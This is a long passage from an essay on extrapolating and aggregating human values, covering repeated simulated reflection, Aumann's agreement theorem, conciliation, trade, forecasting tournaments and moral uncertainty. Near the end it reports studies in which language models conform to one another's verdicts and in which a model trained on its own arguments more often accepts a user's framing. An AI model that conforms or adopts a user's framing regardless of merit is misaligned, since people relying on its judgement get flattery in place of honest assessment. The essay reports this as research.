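This reply works if Maya has definite values to estimate. If her values are under-defined, the parliament is making a decision for her, and the decision may depend on how the seats are divided. Suppose 70% of the selves extrapolated from her at 25 favor creating happy lives, compared with 40% of those extrapolated from her at 65. If both groups have the same number of seats, the proposal passes with 55%. If the older group has three quarters of the seats, it fails with 47.5%. The essay warns that if most paths lead to madness,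 random selection could produce a "vote by the mad". A parliament may still be a fair way for Maya to make up her mind, as long as nobody treats its verdict as evidence of values she already had.

### Repeating the reflection

A designer can look for under-defined values by running Maya's reflection many times from the same starting point, with small changes, and comparing the results. Forethought expects that advanced AI will eventually let each person run billions of simulated reflections, so the test is possible in principle.

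Two simple models show why a single run is not enough. In the first, Maya is learning a fact, represented by the bias of a coin. Each toss represents an argument, and heads means the argument favors creating happy lives. She starts by treating every bias as equally likely, so after h heads in n tosses, her estimate of the chance of heads is (h + 1)/(n + 2).

In the second model, each argument Maya accepts makes her more receptive to others like it. The model is Pólya's urn, which starts with one white ball and one black ball. Maya repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same color. The share of white balls represents how far she favors creating happy lives. After h white draws in n, that share is also (h + 1)/(n + 2).

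An observer who initially considers every coin bias equally likely gives any sequence of heads and tails the same probability as the matching sequence of white and black draws from the urn. A single run, however long, therefore provides no evidence about which Maya they are watching. Her view settles in both models, and in the urn model her position is a martingale, so the test for excess movement would not detect a problem.

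Repeating the run distinguishes the learner from the urn. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the learner's estimate approaches 0.7 in every run. The urn's share of white balls is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1, and two runs will end more than 0.2 apart 64% of the time. The table gives the standard deviation of Maya's position across runs.

| Arguments in each run | Learning about a fact | Reinforcing her own leanings |
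|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.29 |

Gloor takes different outcomes as a sign that values are under-defined, but the learner's runs also differ at first. The designer should therefore check whether the differences shrink as the runs get longer. Maya's runs will converge as she gets more information if she is only uncertain, but will stay apart if her values are under-defined.

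They may even move further apart. Forethought describes moral reflection as a partly random walk, in which people who have taken only a few steps are bound to be close together. In a purely random walk, the typical distance between two walkers grows with the square root of the number of steps, so taking 100 times as many steps typically leaves them ten times as far apart. A designer who tested only short reflections could wrongly conclude that Maya's values were well defined.

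*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) provides some evidence that agents can each settle without reaching a common endpoint. Baumgaertner and Lassiter modeled a community of agents who each seek a reflective equilibrium. The model guaranteed that each agent would settle, but the community rarely converged on a small number of endpoints. However, they compared different agents, and repeated runs of one person's reflection would start closer together.

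The designer also has to vary more than one feature of the procedure. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports tests of a language model before and after training on its own moral arguments. Reversing the order of the options changed the model's verdict on 14.3% of highly ambiguous moral dilemmas before training and 6.6% afterward. But the trained model accepted a user's framing of a problem more often, by 4.3 percentage points according to a separate judge model. It was also about as likely as before to side with whoever was telling the story, whichever side of the conflict they were on. A test that varied only the order would have missed these faults. A simulated Maya could likewise become insensitive to order while remaining sensitive to wording or company, although a language model is not an idealized person.

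Even ten choices with two options each give 1,024 versions of the procedure, so the designer may have to try a random sample. The sample must be large to catch rare outcomes. If one run in 20 ends differently from the rest, a sample of 20 runs has a 36% chance of including no such run. Reducing that chance below 5% takes 59 runs.

When runs disagree, one copy may have missed an argument. The designer can check this by having the copies exchange their write-ups. If the disagreement disappears because one of them learned something, missing information caused it. If each understands the other's reasons and keeps her own view, Maya's values are probably under-defined. The designer should record the original results before the exchange, since a copy might give in to social pressure.

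Agreement between runs can also mislead. Gloor imagines a candy so delicious that people would abandon their other values to eat more of it, and says that to them this might feel like being convinced of a candy-focused morality. Every run in which Maya ate the candy could end the same way. An adviser with a hidden bias could also make runs agree, so some runs should use a different adviser and leave out any experience that might override her values as the candy does.

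The runs might also agree that Maya has no definite view. Gloor pictures a person looking at fog that may hide either one mountain (the true morality) or several equally defensible ones. The person's values can turn out to be under-defined because the fog clears and they cannot choose between the mountains, or because they head for different mountains in different runs. Comparing runs reveals only the second case, so the designer also has to check whether Maya reaches a definite view within each run.

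### When under-defined values are acceptable

Some of Maya's values may survive every reasonable procedure. Gloor accepts that some moral claims, such as that it is wrong to torture innocent children, are almost universally compelling, though he thinks they settle few questions in population ethics. Carlsmith expects his possible ideal selves to disagree about a lot, but he expects hardly any of them to want to spend their resources on eating bricks.

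The designer should therefore compare the runs on each decision. Suppose that in 100 runs, Maya favors filling the galaxy with happy people 55 times and opposes it 45 times, but always opposes creating people who would live in misery. The AI has good grounds for treating the last view as hers, although even if she would dissent from it in 3% of runs, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no dissent in 100. It has much weaker grounds for treating the 55-to-45 majority as her view, because a slightly different mix of procedures could reverse the result.

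Differences between runs matter less when they lead to the same action. Gloor thinks values can remain under-defined on many points without affecting what a person does. He also sees nothing wrong with someone knowingly accepting that their reflection may leave a question open. He objects only when they would have reflected differently if they had understood the situation. For example, Maya might avoid forming convictions because she expects the moral truth to become clear on its own, and end up with no view on something she cares about. The AI should therefore warn her beforehand that there may be no such truth, and ask what she would want it to do in that case.

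If a large, irreversible decision depends on an under-defined value, more runs won't settle it, and Maya may have to choose. Her choice need not seem arbitrary to her. Gloor compares it to pursuing athletic fitness, which can mean training for a marathon or a 100-meter sprint. A runner can devote herself to one while accepting that the other is equally defensible. But if the AI picked one of Maya's runs and called the result her extrapolated volition, it would attribute to her a choice she never made.

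The AI could instead show today's Maya the range of results and let her decide, but she might reject all of them. Forethought gives the example of someone who is buying their partner a birthday gift and suspects that, after countless years of ethical reflection, they would want to spend the money differently. They may well buy the gift anyway. Today's Maya also lacks the knowledge her copies acquired, and the AI may be unable to explain it to her. Forethought compares such an explanation to convincing a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE that online privacy is important.

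## Checking whether several humble reasoners would agree

Even if Maya reaches the same view every time her reflection is run, Tomas may consistently reach a different one. They might agree if they talked first and took each other seriously. Whether rational people would come to agree this way depends heavily on what they share at the start.

### Aumann's theorem

A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the economist Robert Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior (their credences before either learned anything privately) and their present credences in a claim are common knowledge, then those present credences are equal. This holds even if they learned quite different things and neither knows what the other learned.

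For example, suppose the world is in one of nine equally likely states, numbered 1 to 9. Alice can tell only whether the state is in the group 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Bob can tell only whether it is in 1–4, 5–8 or 9. They want to know how likely it is that the state is 3 or 4. The state is actually 1, so Alice knows only that it is 1, 2 or 3, and her credence that it is 3 or 4 is 1/3. Bob knows only that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4, so his credence is 1/2.

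Each can already work out the other's credence. Alice knows that Bob has the group 1–4. Bob doesn't know whether Alice has 1–3 or 4–6, but her credence would be 1/3 either way. They can still disagree because the credences are not common knowledge. For all Bob knows, the state is 4, in which case Alice would have 4–6 and would think that Bob might have 5–8, which would make his credence 0.

*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) showed that two people with a common prior and finitely many such groups will always come to agree if they take turns announcing their credences and update after each announcement. In the example, this takes four announcements.

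| Announcement | What it rules out | States still possible for anyone listening |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: 1/3 | 7, 8 and 9, where she would have said 0 | 1–6 |
| Bob: 1/2 | 5 and 6, where he would have said 0 | 1–4 |
| Alice: 1/3 | 4, where she would have said 1 | 1–3 |
| Bob: 1/3 | Nothing more | 1–3 |

Bob changes his mind when Alice repeats her estimate, because that rules out state 4. If the state had been 4, Alice would have learned this from Bob's announcement and raised her estimate to 1. They end up agreeing on 1/3, although the claim is false.

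The proof of Aumann's theorem uses the smallest set of states that is common knowledge, which is states 1–3 by the end of this conversation. This set is always made up of whole groups of Alice's, and also of whole groups of Bob's. If Alice's credence is common knowledge, it must be the same in each of her groups in the set, so it is also the probability of the claim across the whole set. The same reasoning applies to Bob's credence. With a common prior, the claim has only one probability across the set, so the two credences must be equal.

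### Inferring what the other person saw

Agreement of this kind is different from compromise. Aumann imagines two people who start by treating every bias of a coin as equally likely. One sees one toss land heads and the other sees another land tails, so their credences that the next toss will be heads are 2/3 and 1/3. When they exchange these numbers, each can infer what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. This is the average of their earlier credences only by coincidence.

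A LessWrong review of the 1982 paper, also titled *We Can't Disagree Forever*, gives a case where averaging goes wrong. A coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 90% of the time or one that lands tails 90% of the time. It is tossed twice, and two people each see one toss, chosen at random and independently. Both see heads, so both are 90% sure that the coin favors heads. Averaging their credences would leave them at 90%. But they may have seen different tosses, so when they learn of each other's credence, both should rise to about 94%. Two humble people who agree may therefore have reason to become more confident.

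Exchanging credences can also fail to convey the relevant evidence. In another of the review's examples, two people each roll a fair die in private and ask whether they got the same number. Both have a credence of 1/6 whatever they rolled, so they learn nothing from hearing each other's credence, although naming their numbers would settle the question. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that such cases are rare in a mathematical sense. If the dice were slightly unfair, so that every number had a different probability, each person could work out the other's roll from a precisely stated credence. But people do not state credences to a tenth of a percent, or know how to decode them. A designer should have the reasoners exchange their evidence and arguments as well as their conclusions.

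*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) identifies a condition under which agreement does bring accuracy. Roughly, learning what one person knows must make it less useful to learn what the other knows. The dice violate this condition because each number is useless without the other. Moral considerations may sometimes be like the dice. Maya might know what a happy life in a crowded galaxy would be like and Tomas might know what it would displace, and neither fact might help much alone.

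### How long agreement takes, and what it looks like on the way

In *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson found that the length of the conversation needed to reach agreement doesn't explain why honest people go on disagreeing. Two people can bring their estimates within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ by exchanging at most on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, however much each of them knows.

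The limits on revision for a single Bayesian explain why. After Alice announces her credence, Bob's next credence, averaged over everything he might know, must equal hers. The sequence of announcements is therefore a martingale, and the squared gaps between successive announcements add up to at most 0.25 on average. Suppose Alice and Bob want to be within 0.1 of each other with 95% probability. Each announcement that fails this test adds at least 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 to the expected total, so at most 0.25/0.0005 = 500 can fail.

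For N people, Aaronson's bound is on the order of Nd²/(δε²), where d is the largest number of steps a message needs to get from one person to another. If 100 people can all talk directly, d is 1. If they stand in a line and talk only to their neighbors, d is 99 and the bound is nearly 10,000 times larger. Simulating the conversation with limited computing power is much harder, and Aaronson describes his method as impractical. Agreeing on an action can also take longer than agreeing on a credence. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) shows that two agents who tell each other which action they expect to be best may need arbitrarily many bits to agree, even in problems that require little communication to solve well.

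Human arguments don't work this way. Aaronson points out that if Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance of arriving by 2050 and Alice replies that she thinks it is 90%, she should expect her reply to move him to 90% on average. Few people expect this when they state a contrary opinion.

A designer may be unable to tell from the transcript of a discussion whether the participants are rational. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) proved that any finite sequence of announced credences could be the start of a conversation between two ideal Bayesians, as long as no one disagrees with a speaker who claims certainty. Two people could both say 1/4 for many rounds and then jump together to 3/4. Or one could repeat 3/4 while the other repeats 1/4, until the second suddenly switches to 3/4. Participants may therefore be making progress when they seem deadlocked, and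 an apparent agreement may not last. The designer has to look at the participants' reasons for their credences, or test the same participants on many questions.

### Why a shared prior is a weak assumption for values

Aumann took the assumption of a common prior from the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that people given exactly the same information have no rational basis for different credences. But Aumann wrote that reconciling people's credences makes sense when it amounts to exchanging information, but not when the differences in their priors are "innate".

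Suppose there is a correct answer about whether happy lives are good, but Maya starts with a credence of 0.9 that they are and Tomas starts at 0.1. They share every argument they know, and both judge that these arguments, taken together, are three times as likely to exist if such lives are good as if they are not. Maya's odds go from 9 to 1 up to 27 to 1, which raises her credence to 0.96. Tomas's odds go from 1 to 9 up to 3 to 9, which raises his to 0.25. They remain far apart even though each knows everything the other knows. Evidence strong enough to settle the question would bring them together, but Tomas would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 81 to 1 to move from his starting credence to Maya's.

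They may not agree on the ratio either. In ethics, people disagree about whether a strong intuition that creating happy lives is good counts as evidence, and how much. Experiments can overwhelm differing priors about physics, but nobody has a comparable experiment for population ethics.

Aaronson discusses an argument against stopping there, which he traces to Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson. If two people's priors differ, something must have caused the difference, such as a friend, a teacher or a gene. Before that influence they had no basis for disagreeing, so each can ask what entitles them to favor the prior they happened to get. Aaronson suggests imagining that an accident at birth swapped the two priors. The argument is a strong reason for humility if Maya and Tomas are both seeking the same truth, since an accident is unlikely to have favored either of them. It is much weaker if their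 priors express what each ultimately cares about. Maya's love for her sister is also an accident of birth, but she makes no mistake by caring more about her own sister than about Tomas's.

### Moving toward people who disagree

In the philosophy of disagreement, conciliation means moving one's credence toward that of an equally able person who disagrees. It doesn't require a common prior, so it might bring humble people together where Aumann's theorem does not apply. The philosopher Adam Elga defended a strong version, called the equal weight view, in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006). In his sense, a person's peer on a claim is someone they think would be as likely as they are to be mistaken if the two disagreed about it. When two peers do disagree, each should think that both are equally likely to be right.

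Elga argues for this with an example. Two friends who consider themselves equally good at judging horse races watch one together, and each is confident that a different horse won. Suppose one of them were entitled to be 70% sure of being right. After 100 such disagreements, that person could conclude that they had been right about 70 times and were therefore the better judge, without ever seeing a result. Elga considers this absurd even if the person really is the better judge. The argument therefore also counts against the "right reasons" view, on which whoever assessed the evidence correctly may keep their view.

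Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of disagreement*, uses a restaurant bill to argue for conciliation. Two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out each person's share in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Both should become much less confident in their answers. If one of them had got $280 for a modest dinner, the other could reasonably remain confident. Elga explains that the equal weight view allows this, because someone thinking about the case in advance would expect an answer that looked insane to be wrong.

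If Maya applied the equal weight view to every moral dispute, she might have to suspend judgment on nearly all of them, which many philosophers regard as spineless. Elga replies that people seldom count their moral opponents as peers. A person may think a friend is as good as they are at arithmetic but not at judging euthanasia. Even setting aside her reasoning about happy lives, Maya knows that Tomas rejects much of what she believes about ethics, which gives her grounds to think he is less reliable on the subject.

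This avoids spinelessness, but it means that people who disagree on one moral question will move toward each other and people who disagree on most of them will not, even though an extrapolation scheme most needs conciliation in the second case. It also lets an arrogant person escape the rule by thinking badly of opponents. A designer could limit this by having reasoners judge one another only by standards both sides accept, such as factual accuracy and the ability to state an opponent's argument fairly.

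If the question has no answer, neither Maya nor Tomas is mistaken, so neither view is evidence against the other. They may still want to compromise out of fairness, but their disagreement would give them no reason to change what they value.

### Whether the rule applies to itself

Many able philosophers reject conciliation. Suppose Maya is sure that conciliation is correct and meets one of them, a peer who is equally sure that people should stand firm. Under conciliation, she should lower her credence in conciliation itself to 0.5. She then talks to Tomas, whom she also considers a peer. Her credence on happy lives is 0.7 and his is 0.1, so under conciliation she should move to 0.4. But she now thinks it as likely as not that she should stay at 0.7. She can't fully follow conciliation and also trust it only as much as it requires.

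Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, accepted that unrestricted conciliation gives incoherent advice. He proposed that people give ground on many subjects but not on disagreement itself. Blessenohl (2015), in *Self-Exempting Conciliationism is Arbitrary*, explains Elga's argument that any complete method for responding to evidence must be dogmatic about its own correctness, because otherwise it will sometimes give contradictory instructions. Every rule about disagreement would then need this exemption, not just conciliation.

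Blessenohl thinks this fails to justify the combination. The usual argument for conciliation is that disagreement from an able person is evidence that one has made a mistake. That applies to disagreement from philosophers who reject conciliation as much as from friends who add up a bill differently. Someone who exempts the rule from itself therefore relies on the argument in ordinary cases but rejects its conclusion when the disagreement is about conciliation.

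John Pittard offered a defense based on two ways of deferring to someone. Maya can move her credence toward her opponent's, or she can avoid relying on premises the opponent rejects. Usually she can do both, but if she gives up confidence in conciliation because conciliation requires it, she relies on a premise her opponent rejects. On this view, standing firm is no less deferential than giving way. Blessenohl replies that the evidence-based case for conciliation does not support treating the two kinds of deference as equal. He adds that the defense would not apply to an opponent who merely has doubts about conciliation.

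Dixon (2024), in *No hope for conciliationism*, argues that conciliation permanently undermines itself and that philosophers should abandon it. Weintraub (2023), in *Who's Afraid of Disagreement about Disagreement?*, defends one answer to this problem and concludes that the equal weight view requires less suspension of judgment than people usually assume.

A designer can avoid the contradiction without resolving this dispute by making the rule part of the procedure instead of one of the reasoners' beliefs. A jury can decide by majority vote while its members argue about whether majority voting is wise. The simulated people could likewise doubt the rule that combines their views, and vote at a set time to replace it. But the rule would then come from the designer, at least at first, and not from anyone's reflection.

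### How humility can lead a group to a bad agreement

Suppose Maya has a credence of 0.9 and never changes it. Tomas starts at 0.5 and, being humble, moves halfway toward her each time they talk. He goes to 0.7, then 0.8, then 0.85, and after ten rounds he is within 0.0004 of her. They end up agreeing on Maya's view, even though she never took his into account.

Adding more humble people slows this down but doesn't prevent it. Suppose nine humble people start at 0.3, one stubborn person stays at 0.9, and in each round the nine move halfway toward the average of all ten. The gap between the nine and the stubborn person shrinks by 5% per round, so half of it is gone after 14 rounds and nine tenths after 45. If the simulated people talk for thousands of years, as an extrapolation might have them do, one person who never yields can determine the result.

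Tomas mistakenly counts the same opinion many times. When he first hears Maya's 0.9, he learns something about her evidence. If she repeats it without responding to anything he said, he learns nothing new, yet he adjusts his credence as if a second person had disagreed with him. The equal weight view doesn't require this, because it is about two people's independent assessments. If he and Maya each counted the other's original credence once, both would go to 0.7.

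An observer might not be able to tell this from good teaching. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis describe conversations in which an expert repeats one opinion while a student gradually comes to agree, and both are fully rational. The difference is whether Maya knows more than Tomas or simply won't change her mind. A designer can test this beforehand by giving her a strong objection to something she believes and checking whether her credence falls.

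The designer should also record everyone's view before discussion and compare these views with the group's conclusion. If the group ends up close to its most confident members whichever side they are on, the procedure favors confidence. Requiring humility would remove the problem only if every reasoner met the requirement. A scheme that makes 99% of its reasoners humbler may increase the influence of the other 1%.

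### Why reflection may leave people apart

Even if no one in a group is stubborn, there may be nothing to make their views converge. In *Convergence and Compromise*, written for Forethought, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think it unlikely, even under reasonably good conditions, that most people with power would come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it.

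The argument applies whether or not there is a moral truth. If there is one, it would probably strike most people as strange, and they might learn it without caring, or avoid learning it because they did not want to be moved by it. If there is none, the designer has to rely on people's own ways of idealizing themselves, and two people may set the free parameters of that process differently. Ethics itself also has free parameters, such as which theory of wellbeing is right, whether anything besides wellbeing matters, and how to trade one good against another. Small differences add up quickly, so two people with an 80% chance of agreeing on each of ten independent questions would have only an 11% chance of agreeing on all ten.

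Forethought's model of reflection as a partly random walk also applies to different people. If two people's views wander at random from the same point, they typically end up about 1.4 times as far from each other as either is from that point. The model leaves out anything that might draw them to the same answer, such as a decisive argument, so it does not show that no such pull exists.

Present agreement is weaker evidence of convergence than it looks. Nearly everyone values health, partly because it helps them achieve almost any other goal. Once technology has made everybody healthy, someone who wants the most intense pleasure possible and someone who wants people to get what they prefer may want very different lives. People also have reasons to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under heavy pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. An outward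 concession can become a sincere belief within a few generations, and the same could happen among simulated people who have "grown up farther together".

Some readers told MacAskill and Moorhouse that after reflection they would still want others to get what those others want, which would bring people's aims closer together. The essay compares this hope to a six-year-old's certainty that a classmate will always be their best friend.

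These arguments count strongly against expecting a shared utility function. Forethought asks whether people would agree closely enough to reach a future near the best possible one, and it thinks only a narrow range of futures qualifies. CEV can work with much less agreement. Two people who disagree about which experiences are best may still agree that nobody should be tortured, and free parameters don't affect that agreement.

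### Trade in place of agreement

MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in partial convergence followed by trade. A minority, perhaps as small as one person in a million, would come to care about what is really good and would then trade with everyone else. They compare this minority to a multimillionaire who wants every Roman coin that shows Julius Caesar. The multimillionaire could buy most of them with a tiny share of the world's wealth, because their owners care about them less.

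Suppose Maya and Tomas have to divide 100 galaxies. Maya gets 1 point from each galaxy of happy people. Tomas wants a good life for people he can relate to, so he gets 90 points from the home galaxy and 10 from the other 99 together. If they split every galaxy evenly, each gets 50 points. If Tomas takes the home galaxy and Maya takes the rest, he gets 90 and she gets 99, without either of them changing their mind about anything.

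Maya and Tomas gain nothing from trade if they care about the same thing in opposite ways. If Tomas values each empty galaxy as much as Maya values each full one, every galaxy she gains is one he loses. Forethought expects trade to help least with views like these, whose demands grow in proportion to the resources available. It also observes that views that seem similar can be the hardest to reconcile. For example, two people who want to devote the universe to worshipping different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

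Threats could make trade worse than no trade. If Tomas cares about animals and Maya does not, Maya could extract concessions from him by credibly threatening to mistreat animals. Suppose people carry out threats with 1% of all resources. If harms count as much as benefits, this reduces the value of the future from 100% of its potential to 98%. If harms count 100 times as much, the future is worse than nothing. Concentrated power would also undermine trade, since the people with the best values might have nothing to bargain with. Majority rule could undermine it too, by banning what a minority values most.

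Humility can help if bargaining happens early. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that nobody yet knows what their views will be after reflection, so people may accept a fair procedure now that they would reject once they knew the result. If Maya thinks she might end up in a small minority, she has a selfish reason to protect minorities. The designer should therefore have the reasoners agree on rules for division and a ban on threats before they learn how their reflections end.

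### What happened when forecasters argued

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives some idea of how much discussion changes well-informed people's views. Its 169 participants included experts on various risks and "superforecasters", who had excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, with rewards for accuracy and for persuasive explanations. Months of discussion did little to bring the two groups together. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

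The institute then organized an eight-week adversarial collaboration on the same subject, in which eleven people who were concerned about AI and eleven skeptics worked together to find out why they disagreed. At the end, the median estimate of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the skeptics. The odds differ by a factor of about 200. The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers ought to change their minds. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the roughly 20-point gap by only about 1 percentage point.

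But the gap depended on the question. When the organizers asked about a wider range of severe harms from AI over the next thousand years, the medians were 40% and 30%. A designer who finds disagreement should check whether rewording the question reduces it.

Events have since tested some related forecasts. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two had reached $100 billion by July. These results concern the speed of progress and do not settle how dangerous AI is, but they show the risk of deferring to forecasters because of their good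 record. If the experts had humbly adopted the superforecasters' expectations about progress, the two groups would have agreed, but the experts would have been further from the truth.

### What happened when language models argued

Language models allow a more direct test, because researchers can run the same moral discussion many times. In *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates* (2025), Pratik Sachdeva and Tom van Nuenen asked three models, since superseded, to decide who was to blame in 1,000 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. When they answered simultaneously and then saw one another's answers, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict 0.6% to 3.1% of the time, and the other two changed theirs 28% to 41% of the time. Any agreement would therefore mostly come from the other models adopting GPT-4.1's verdict, as with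 Tomas and Maya, who would not change her mind.

When the models answered in turn, GPT-4.1 and Gemini conformed readily to earlier answers, and the order of speaking strongly affected their verdicts. Since GPT-4.1 held firm in the other format, the quality of the arguments can't fully explain why it changed its verdicts in this one. Conformity probably accounts for much of the agreement when the models answered in turn. But some arguments also seemed to matter, because appeals to certain values were especially likely to precede a change of verdict.

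Discussion can also push every participant in the same direction. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, by Anita Keshmirian and colleagues, also from 2025, compared six models judging moral dilemmas alone with the same models in groups of two or three. In dilemmas about directly harming one person to help more people, the groups found the harm more acceptable. The models had learned no new facts about the cases, so their agreement may reflect how they talk to each other more than the dilemmas themselves. Training on argument may not remove this dependence on conversation, since the model that learned from its own moral arguments in the 2026 study became more receptive to a user's framing.

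### What factual tests can show about values

Even after discussion, the forecasters disagreed about whether an event would happen, although they shared relevant evidence and were rewarded for accuracy. People who argue about values have no future event to wait for, so it would be surprising if the same kind of discussion brought them closer together. This is a reason not to assume that humility and good arguments are enough for agreement. But the forecasters had only weeks or months, and idealized people would have much more time and knowledge, so we don't know where very long reflection would lead them.

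Agreement on facts would show less than failure to agree does. Reasoners may converge on the boiling point of a liquid because repeated measurements correct their errors. Without that correction, they might diverge or come to agree with whoever sounds most certain.

Factual questions are most useful for finding out what makes a group agree. The designer can choose questions with known answers that most of the group initially gets wrong. If most members started out right, conformity would look like learning. Some groups see only one another's verdicts, and others see only the arguments, without knowing who made them or how many people accept them. If groups that see only verdicts move as far as those that see only arguments, the agreement comes from conformity. If groups that see only arguments move toward the correct answer, some of the change comes from the arguments. Adding a confident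 member who is wrong shows how easily one person can mislead the group.

A procedure that fails these tests should not decide questions of value, where nobody could detect the same failure. Even a procedure that passes could produce agreement on values that is based only on how the discussion went. The designer can reduce that risk by keeping arguments about values anonymous too, and by running several groups that have no contact with one another. If separate groups of humble people reach the same prohibition, that is much better evidence than a single group's consensus, however large the group.

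## Acting on calibrated confidence

Even if Maya and Tomas never agree about happy lives, an AI may find an act that both would choose. They report their credences in the competing moral views, and the AI applies a rule that turns those credences into a choice, so neither of them has to become certain first.

People already reason this way about ordinary facts. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, imagines a 1-in-1,000 chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity in 20 years. A million-dollar device could deflect it, and we should obviously build the device even though we will almost certainly never need it. Sepielli asks whether the same reasoning works when the uncertainty is about morality.

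### Weighing each act by credence

In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) argue that it does. They use "choiceworthiness" for the strength of the reasons to choose an act, and recommend the act with the highest expected choiceworthiness. To calculate it, the AI multiplies the act's choiceworthiness on each moral view by the reasoner's credence in that view, and adds the results.

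Suppose the AI can fill the nearby galaxies with happy people (act A), settle only a few of those galaxies (B), or leave them all empty and use all its resources to help people who already exist (C). On view T1, creating happy lives is good, while on view T2, only people who will exist whichever act the AI chooses matter. Maya has a credence of 0.7 in T1 and 0.3 in T2, and Tomas has 0.4 in T1 and 0.6 in T2.

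| Act | Score on T1 | Score on T2 | Maya's total | Tomas's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −20 | 1.0 | −8.0 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| C | −10 | 12 | −3.4 | 3.2 |

Maya's total for B, for example, is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 5 = 5.7. Both choose B, although Maya thinks T1 is probably right and Tomas thinks T2 is.

They have a lot of room for disagreement. For someone with credence p in T1, the totals are 30p − 20 for A, p + 5 for B and 12 − 22p for C. B therefore beats C when p is above 7/23 (about 0.30) and beats A when p is below 25/29 (about 0.86). Maya's credence could vary between 0.4 and 0.8 from day to day, or from one run of her reflection to the next, and the AI would still get the same instruction.

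But the agreement depends on their doubt. If Maya's credence were 0.95 she would choose A, and if Tomas's were 0.05 he would choose C. B isn't the best act on either view, so they would abandon it if they learned which view was right. Humility helps here in a way it did not in the earlier tests, because moderate credences lead people with different values to the same hedge.

A simpler rule would have each person follow the view they find most likely. Maya would then choose A and Tomas would choose C, each of which scores worst on the other person's favorite view. MacAskill and colleagues note that the result of this rule also depends on how finely people divide up moral views. If Maya notices that T1 comes in three slightly different versions and gives them 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2, her most likely view becomes T2, at 0.3, and she switches from A to C. Reflection tends to produce distinctions like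 these. Splitting T1 this way doesn't change expected choiceworthiness as long as the three versions give these acts the same scores.

Their main argument for treating moral and factual uncertainty alike is that people can't always tell them apart. Suppose Sophie is certain that she shouldn't eat an animal that is a person, but unsure whether a chicken is one. She doesn't know if her doubt is about what chickens can experience, which is a question of fact, or about what makes something a person in the moral sense. If the two kinds of doubt needed different rules, she might have reason to put a great deal of effort into classifying her doubt before ordering dinner, which seems bizarre.

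### Comparing the stakes of different views

Multiplying every score on T2 by 10 gives A −200, B 50 and C 120. Maya's total is then 19.2 for B and 29 for C, and Tomas's is 32.4 for B and 68 for C. Both now choose C, though neither has changed their credences and T2 still ranks the acts in the same order.

If the multiplier were 2 instead, Maya would stay with B and Tomas would move to C. They agree on B only if the multiplier is between about 0.37 and 1.5, and on C only if it is above about 5.3. The wide range of credences that favored B is therefore less reassuring than it looked, because it depends on counting a point on T1 as worth the same as a point on T2.

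T2 itself doesn't determine the multiplier. The scores record the order of the acts and the relative size of the gaps between them. Multiplying every score by 10 still leaves the gap between A and B at 25/7 times the gap between B and C. The units of temperature scales are also arbitrary, but we can use a thermometer to find how Celsius and Fahrenheit correspond, and no instrument does this for moral theories. Even closely related views can be hard to put on a common scale. Prioritarians think that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. Compared with utilitarians, they might be giving extra weight to the badly off or less weight to the well off, and MacAskill and colleagues see no principled way to decide which.

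The comparison is easier when two views differ on a single issue. Total utilitarians and people who count only those who already exist can agree completely about how to treat existing people, so those cases are a natural basis for a common unit. This suits Maya's question well but creates another difficulty. Suppose a plan would create a trillion happy lives and take away everything good in the lives of the 8 billion people who exist, with each life counting as 1. Someone with a credence of only 0.01 in the total view would calculate an expected value of 0.01 × 992 billion − 0.99 × 8 billion, or about 2 billion, and have to support the plan.

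Philosophers call this swamping. Brian Hedden gives a similar case about total and average utilitarianism. A policy raises the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halves average happiness. If a unit of total wellbeing counts as much as a unit of average wellbeing, a person must support the policy unless they are more than 99.9999999916% sure that the average view is right. Hedden thinks this is crazy. Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord, who studied such cases in detail, are inclined to accept the conclusion.

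When two views have no common unit, MacAskill and colleagues recommend equalizing their influence by giving their scores the same variance, or spread. The AI subtracts each view's average score from its scores, then divides by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance. In the example, the best act is then B for both Maya (0.46, against 0.23 for A) and Tomas (0.45, against 0.01 for C). Multiplying T2's scores by 10 no longer changes the result, because the division cancels it.

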